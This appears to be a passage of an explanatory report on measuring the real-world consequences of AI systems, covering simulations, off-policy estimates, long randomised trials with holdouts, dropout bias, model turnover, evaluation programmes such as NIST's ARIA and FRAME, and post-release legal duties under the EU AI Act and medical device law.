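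### People outside the model

None of the three methods captures collateral effects automatically. A simulation includes other people only if its designers add them. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version with competing vending machines at one location, evaluators could add up every agent's profit to see whether one agent gained at the others' expense. The financial simulation can't capture effects on other people, because its investment returns don't depend on how many people follow the advice. In real markets, prices might change for everyone if millions of savers bought the same funds.

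Historical records may include what happened to other people, but only under the decision someone actually made. In the supplier example, they might show that the supplier's staff lost their jobs, but not whether another contract would have saved those jobs.

Estimates from logs can be precise but wrong when people affect one another. In the road example, if the old policy had sent a random 100 of the 1,000 drivers to road B, importance sampling would predict 12-minute trips under a policy that sent all 1,000 there. Those trips would actually take 30 minutes.

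### Comparing simulated and real results

Few published results link simulated scores to real ones. Anthropic describes its office shop as a way to see how Vending-Bench's results carry over to the physical world. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had set up seven real vending machines by August 2025, mostly in the offices of AI companies. Lessons from its real machines led Andon Labs to add problems that the first version of the simulation had left out. The second version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands.

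Futurism describes an AI that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's office. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The article contrasts this failure with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2. But the two cases differ in both model and setting, so comparing them can't show whether the newer model would do better in a real office.

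A better test would run the same models in the simulation and in real shops, then compare the rankings. It would need more than ten models because, as with the GitHub Copilot benchmarks, a sample that small could easily miss a useful relationship. Evaluators could also change one thing in both settings, such as raising prices by 10%, and compare the effects. They could learn more this way than by comparing profits, which could be similar even in an unrealistic simulation if its errors canceled out.

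Researchers could test the financial simulation in a similar way by giving AI advice to randomly chosen savers, following them for two years, and comparing the results with the simulation's first two years. A close match would support the simulation's assumptions about how people earn, spend and save in the short run, but not its predictions about retirement. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues did test simulated consequences against people's choices, but each choice took only a few minutes.

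Off-policy estimates are easier to check. A company can record its estimate for a new policy, run an A/B test, and compare the estimate with the result. If it does this for many policies, it can learn how large the errors usually are and whether they grow with the number of decisions. But a week-long A/B test can check only a week's worth of decisions, so checking an estimate that covers a year still takes a year-long experiment.

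## Long trials and follow-up after release

In a long trial, researchers randomly assign people to the new system or the old one and follow them until the end of the consequence horizon. A company can run such a trial without delaying a release if it keeps a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old system after everyone else switches.

### Planning the trial

Suppose a company is about to give 100,000 people a new version of its careers assistant. It first has to decide how long to measure the assistant's effects. Advice to retrain may lower someone's income for a year and raise it afterwards, so a six-month trial could get the direction of the effect wrong. The company can write down how the advice is supposed to help, estimate how long each step takes, and set its measurement dates to match. Before any results arrive, it should also name one main outcome and one main date, such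 as the share of people in work after 24 months, so that it can't later report whichever measure and date look best.

The company also needs to list who else the advice might affect, such as users' families and other people applying for the same jobs. If users get jobs that their neighbours would otherwise have got, the company would have to randomise whole towns to measure the overall effect.

The size of the holdout determines how precise the result is. With n₁ people on the new version, n₀ in the holdout and a share p of people in work, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

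√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

If half of all users are in work, a holdout of 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for an even split. The company could follow just 5,000 people in each group, which would give a standard error of 1 point, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points.

Some people in the holdout will find the new version elsewhere, and some people with access will never open it. Researchers still compare the groups as originally assigned, because people who choose to use a system differ from those who don't. The measured difference is therefore smaller than the effect of using the new version. If using it raises employment by 10 percentage points, and 80% of the group with access and 30% of the holdout use it, the measured difference is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points.

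Evaluators should use outcome data from outside the product where possible, because the product's logs cover only people who keep using it. The Turkish mathematics trial used an exam, and MASAI used cancer diagnoses. The careers company could use payroll records.

### When people drop out

Almost everyone in the UK AI Security Institute's trial answered the follow-up survey, but most of the patients Penda phoned for its first study did not answer. Missing responses bias the result if the people who don't respond in one group differ from those who don't respond in the other.

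In an invented example, the new careers assistant makes no difference, and 60% of people in each group are in work after a year. But people who followed the new version's confident advice and didn't find work are annoyed, and most of them ignore the survey.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In work | 600 | 600 |
| In work and answered the survey | 480 | 384 |
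| Not in work | 400 | 400 |
| Not in work and answered the survey | 160 | 256 |
| Response rate | 64% | 64% |
| Employment rate among those who answered | 75% | 60% |

The survey shows a 15-point gain that doesn't exist. Checking the response rates would not reveal the problem, because they are identical. Surveying ten times as many people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Without any assumption about the 360 people missing from each group, the data leave a wide range of possible effects. If everyone missing from the new group had a job and nobody missing from the old group did, the new version would be 45.6 points better. In the opposite case, it would be 26.4 points worse.

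Statisticians often correct for dropout by giving extra weight to respondents who resemble the missing people in traits such as age and education. That would fail here, because people with the same background respond at different rates depending on whether they found work. A better remedy is to pick a random 100 of the missing people in each group and try hard to reach them, with home visits or payments if necessary. On average, 33 of the 100 from the new group and 60 of the 100 from the old group would have jobs. The corrected employment rate for the new group is then 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% ≈ 60%, the same as for the old group.

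Payroll records would help even more because they include people who never reply. If they left only 5% of each group unaccounted for, the gap between the best and worst cases would shrink from 72 points to 10.

### Harms nobody predicted

Choosing the outcomes in advance protects against selective reporting, but it leaves out any harm that nobody thought of. To find such harms, researchers can add open questions to their surveys and interview a random sample of participants, including people who stopped using the system. They can also compare the groups on everything in the available records. This produces false alarms, since comparing 200 diagnoses at the 5% significance level would flag about ten even if the system had no effect. One solution is to search for differences in half of the participants and test only those differences in the other half.

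Even a large trial will fail to detect very rare harms. Suppose the new version doubles the risk of some serious injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. With 95,000 people on the new version and 5,000 in the holdout, the company would expect about 19 injuries in the first group and none or one in the second. But if the new version made no difference and 19 people were injured, there would be a 38% chance that none of them were in the holdout. So the company would have to investigate individual injuries to see whether its advice had played a part. Incident reports help with this, but they can't show how common a harm is because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

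### When the model changes before the results arrive

Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes of lead on its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks, and a 24-month trial would last about 15 times as long. Products don't necessarily switch models every time the lead changes, but few will still be running the same model when a two-year trial ends.

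A result about a retired model can remain useful if it depends more on people than on the model. The harm to learning in the Turkish trial may be an example, since a newer chatbot that gives better answers could also lead students to do less of the work themselves. By contrast, we can learn little about a different model from the proportion of AI Consult's warnings that experts rated as safe. Researchers can also use old trials to plan new ones, for example by using the treatment failure rate in Penda's trial to work out how many patients a similar trial needs.

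Researchers can also design trials whose results stay useful after any one model is replaced, for example by randomly assigning people to several models from the same class or to a control group. Suppose five models raise the employment rate by an average of 3 percentage points. If their effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth model runs from about 0 to 6 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the interval runs from about −12 to 18, and the average is nearly useless for predicting the next model's effect. Both intervals assume that the sixth model resembles the first five, but a much more capable model may not.

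Another option is to test a deployment policy. A health service could randomly assign clinics to a policy such as "use any model that passes this safety test, show its warnings to clinicians, and review the choice of model every six months". The trial would measure the effect of following the policy, including the changes of model. The result would apply as long as the clinics kept the policy and future models affected patients in similar ways.

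The third option is to evaluate a continuously updated product as a whole. One group gets every update while the holdout group stays on the original version. The difference between the groups after two years is the combined effect of all the updates, so it can't show which ones helped. The comparison also becomes less relevant as the original version ages, since no competitor would still be offering it.

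Overlapping holdouts reduce both problems. Suppose the company releases an update every quarter, keeps a different 1% of users on the previous version each time, and lets them switch after a year. The first holdout stays on version 0 and the second stays on version 1. Comparing these two groups shows how version 1 differs from version 0 over nearly a year, even though everyone else has moved on to versions 2, 3 and 4. At any time, only about 4% of users are on an older version. The company could use the same groups to audit a policy of releasing updates based on offline scores alone. But it has to keep old models running, which may be impossible if it rents them from a developer that withdraws them.

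### Programmes that have produced data

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI applications at three levels. In model testing, the application is given a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules, and in field testing, they use it for realistic tasks. The pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Each application helped with one or more of three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks stood in for more serious risks; revealing a spoiler, for example, represented leaking private or dangerous information.

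NIST (2025) reports that experts annotated 508 conversations and gives example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10. The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while the television application scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. A fixed set of prompts can therefore make an application look more or less risky than it looks in ordinary use. The scores are rough, though, since the model test of the meal planner used only eight prompts. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) also reports that there were only 19 field testers for all seven applications.

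NIST's ARIA pilot did not measure later outcomes. Testers planned a meal and then rated how likely they were to cook it. The data came from such questionnaires and from experts' annotations, which can't show whether anyone cooked the meal or had an allergic reaction to it. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification.

State and federal officials and Stanford researchers, including Ho and Martin, ran a controlled trial in Colorado's benefits administration. They tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of a claim. Ho and colleagues report that staff liked the tool and that results improved on historical baselines, but the trial did not find the time savings the researchers had expected. An agency that had no control group and relied on user satisfaction and a before-and-after comparison might have bought the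 tool to save time. The trial also suggested that the tool may make different reviewers' work more consistent, which could be a reason to use it anyway.

### Programmes that are still plans

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to study AI use on a much larger scale. Schwartz and Waters described the plan in a March 2026 white paper. In FRAME's testing sandbox, thousands of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what they did with the answers. The sandbox would log whether they ignored the AI, overruled it or went back to their old way of working. Researchers would also run scripted chatbot conversations on the same tasks to see what automated testing misses.

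FRAME's metrics hub would turn these records into six groups of indicators:

- who uses a system and how often
- how people fit it into their tasks, and how much rework it causes
- how well it works for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to organisations
- its longer-term effects on culture and society

Repeated rounds with the same participants could reveal some delayed effects, such as growing reliance on AI. But the sandbox recreates workplaces instead of using organisations' own data, and it uses stand-ins for serious harms such as emotional dependence. It would therefore not directly show whether a hospital's patients recovered or a company's customers left. Schwartz and Waters report no trial data, and they leave the exact formulas for the indicators to later work. Sponsors will pay for trials of systems they want to use, but FRAME says they will have no control over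 methods or publication, which will matter most when a result disappoints a sponsor.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. In September, NIST followed it with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Ho and colleagues had found no public evidence that NIST was pursuing its plans for further rounds of ARIA after a reorganisation in 2025. The manual shows that work on the method has continued, but it is not a second round of testing.

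Ho and colleagues propose building continuing evaluation on existing American law. They compare seven methods by how long each observes a system and whether it can measure cause and effect. Only pilots and randomised trials measure cause and effect, and they run for a medium length of time. Audits, quality assurance and performance measurement can run for much longer but have no control group. An agency could measure cause and effect over a longer period by adding random holdouts to its routine quality checks. For example, staff could handle a random 5% of cases without AI for as long as the system is in use, and reviewers could compare the results with those of cases handled with AI.

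They propose matching the amount of evaluation to the risk. Every federal AI project would report performance measures each year, contracts would require suppliers to monitor quality, and high-stakes systems would go through randomised trials. They also suggest an independent organisation modelled on MDRC, a nonprofit that has run randomised trials of American social programmes since the 1970s.

### What the law requires after release

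In the EU, the AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and some used in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these rules apply:

| Systems | Main high-risk requirements apply from |
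|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, which contain the duties to monitor systems and report incidents. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these duties began to apply to AI in many regulated products. But they may have little practical effect before 2027 or 2028. The amended Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the main requirements apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

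Medical device law adds further duties for software that counts as a device:

| Rule | What it requires after release | Does it require data on people's outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | Only for serious incidents |
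| EU Medical Devices Regulation | The manufacturer monitors the device and collects clinical data on its use, or justifies not doing the clinical follow-up | Usually, but without a required control group |
| US medical device reporting rules | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Only for reportable events |
| US postmarket surveillance orders | The manufacturer studies certain devices if the Food and Drug Administration orders it to | If the order calls for it |

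Article 72, in the wording the EU adopted in 2024, goes beyond incident reporting by requiring providers to look actively for problems. But its purpose is to check that a system still complies with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A hiring system could remain accurate and well supervised without anyone measuring what happened to the applicants it rejected. Article 72 also doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because someone asks it for careers advice.

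The clinical follow-up requirement in the Medical Devices Regulation comes closest to measuring outcomes, but a manufacturer can often satisfy it with patient registries, user feedback and published research. These can show how patients fared, but without a comparison group they seldom show how the same patients would have fared had the device not been used.

American federal agencies have broad authority to measure outcomes but seldom use it for AI. The Government Performance and Results Act calls for outcome indicators "as appropriate", and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan evaluations of their significant programmes. Ho and colleagues found that in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but included none in its 2025 evaluation plan. The department's performance measures for a system that flags travellers and cargo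 included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not how often the system was wrong.

Contracts can also prevent evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. Federal guidance from 2025 requires agencies' AI contracts to allow ongoing monitoring, but a later administration could withdraw that guidance.

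### Objections to long follow-up

Long studies are expensive, and few organisations have the staff to run them. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time evaluators, according to Ho and colleagues. Pooling the work, as FRAME proposes, would spread the cost. Using existing records instead of surveys would also make studies cheaper. Organisations can reserve long trials for systems whose mistakes would be serious and slow to appear.

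Following people for years also means holding sensitive information about them. The careers company would need to link its users to their payroll records, and a health study might need medical records. Researchers can ask for consent, follow a random sample instead of everyone, and have a separate organisation link the records and return only group averages. Each safeguard has a drawback. For example, if many people refuse consent, the result may not apply to them. FRAME avoids most of the problem by keeping organisations' private data out of its sandbox, but as a result it can't directly observe what happens to their customers or patients.

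Some developers will object that waiting for late outcomes would keep useful systems from people who need them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation can become procedure for its own sake, but they argue that it can also speed up innovation, because buyers who can see which products work will adopt the good ones sooner. They give no data on whether this happens. Developers can answer the objection more directly with a holdout, since 95% of users can have the new version on the first day.

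The remaining 5% still have to wait, which may seem unfair if the new version is better. If it raises the share of people in work by 2 percentage points, keeping 5,000 people on the old version for two years would leave about 100 of them without a job they would otherwise have had. But the company doesn't know in advance that the new version is better. If it lowers employment by 2 percentage points instead, about 1,900 of the 95,000 people using it will be out of work because of it. With payroll records for everyone, the holdout gives the company a nearly 80% chance of detecting the loss. Without a comparison group, the company would probably blame the job market and leave the new version in place.

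The argument for a holdout weakens as it becomes clearer that the update is better. If a company discovers that its medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose, it should correct the error for everyone immediately. A holdout is much easier to justify when the evidence for an update is a higher output score or better user ratings, because such evidence has often failed to predict outcomes. The company can also give the holdout group the better version as soon as the trial ends.

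Researchers can end a trial early if one group is clearly doing worse, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If they test for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% significance level each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at the early checks. They also need to decide beforehand which results would justify stopping. A rise in deaths or serious injuries should count, but a temporary fall in income may not, because good advice to retrain can lower income in the first year.
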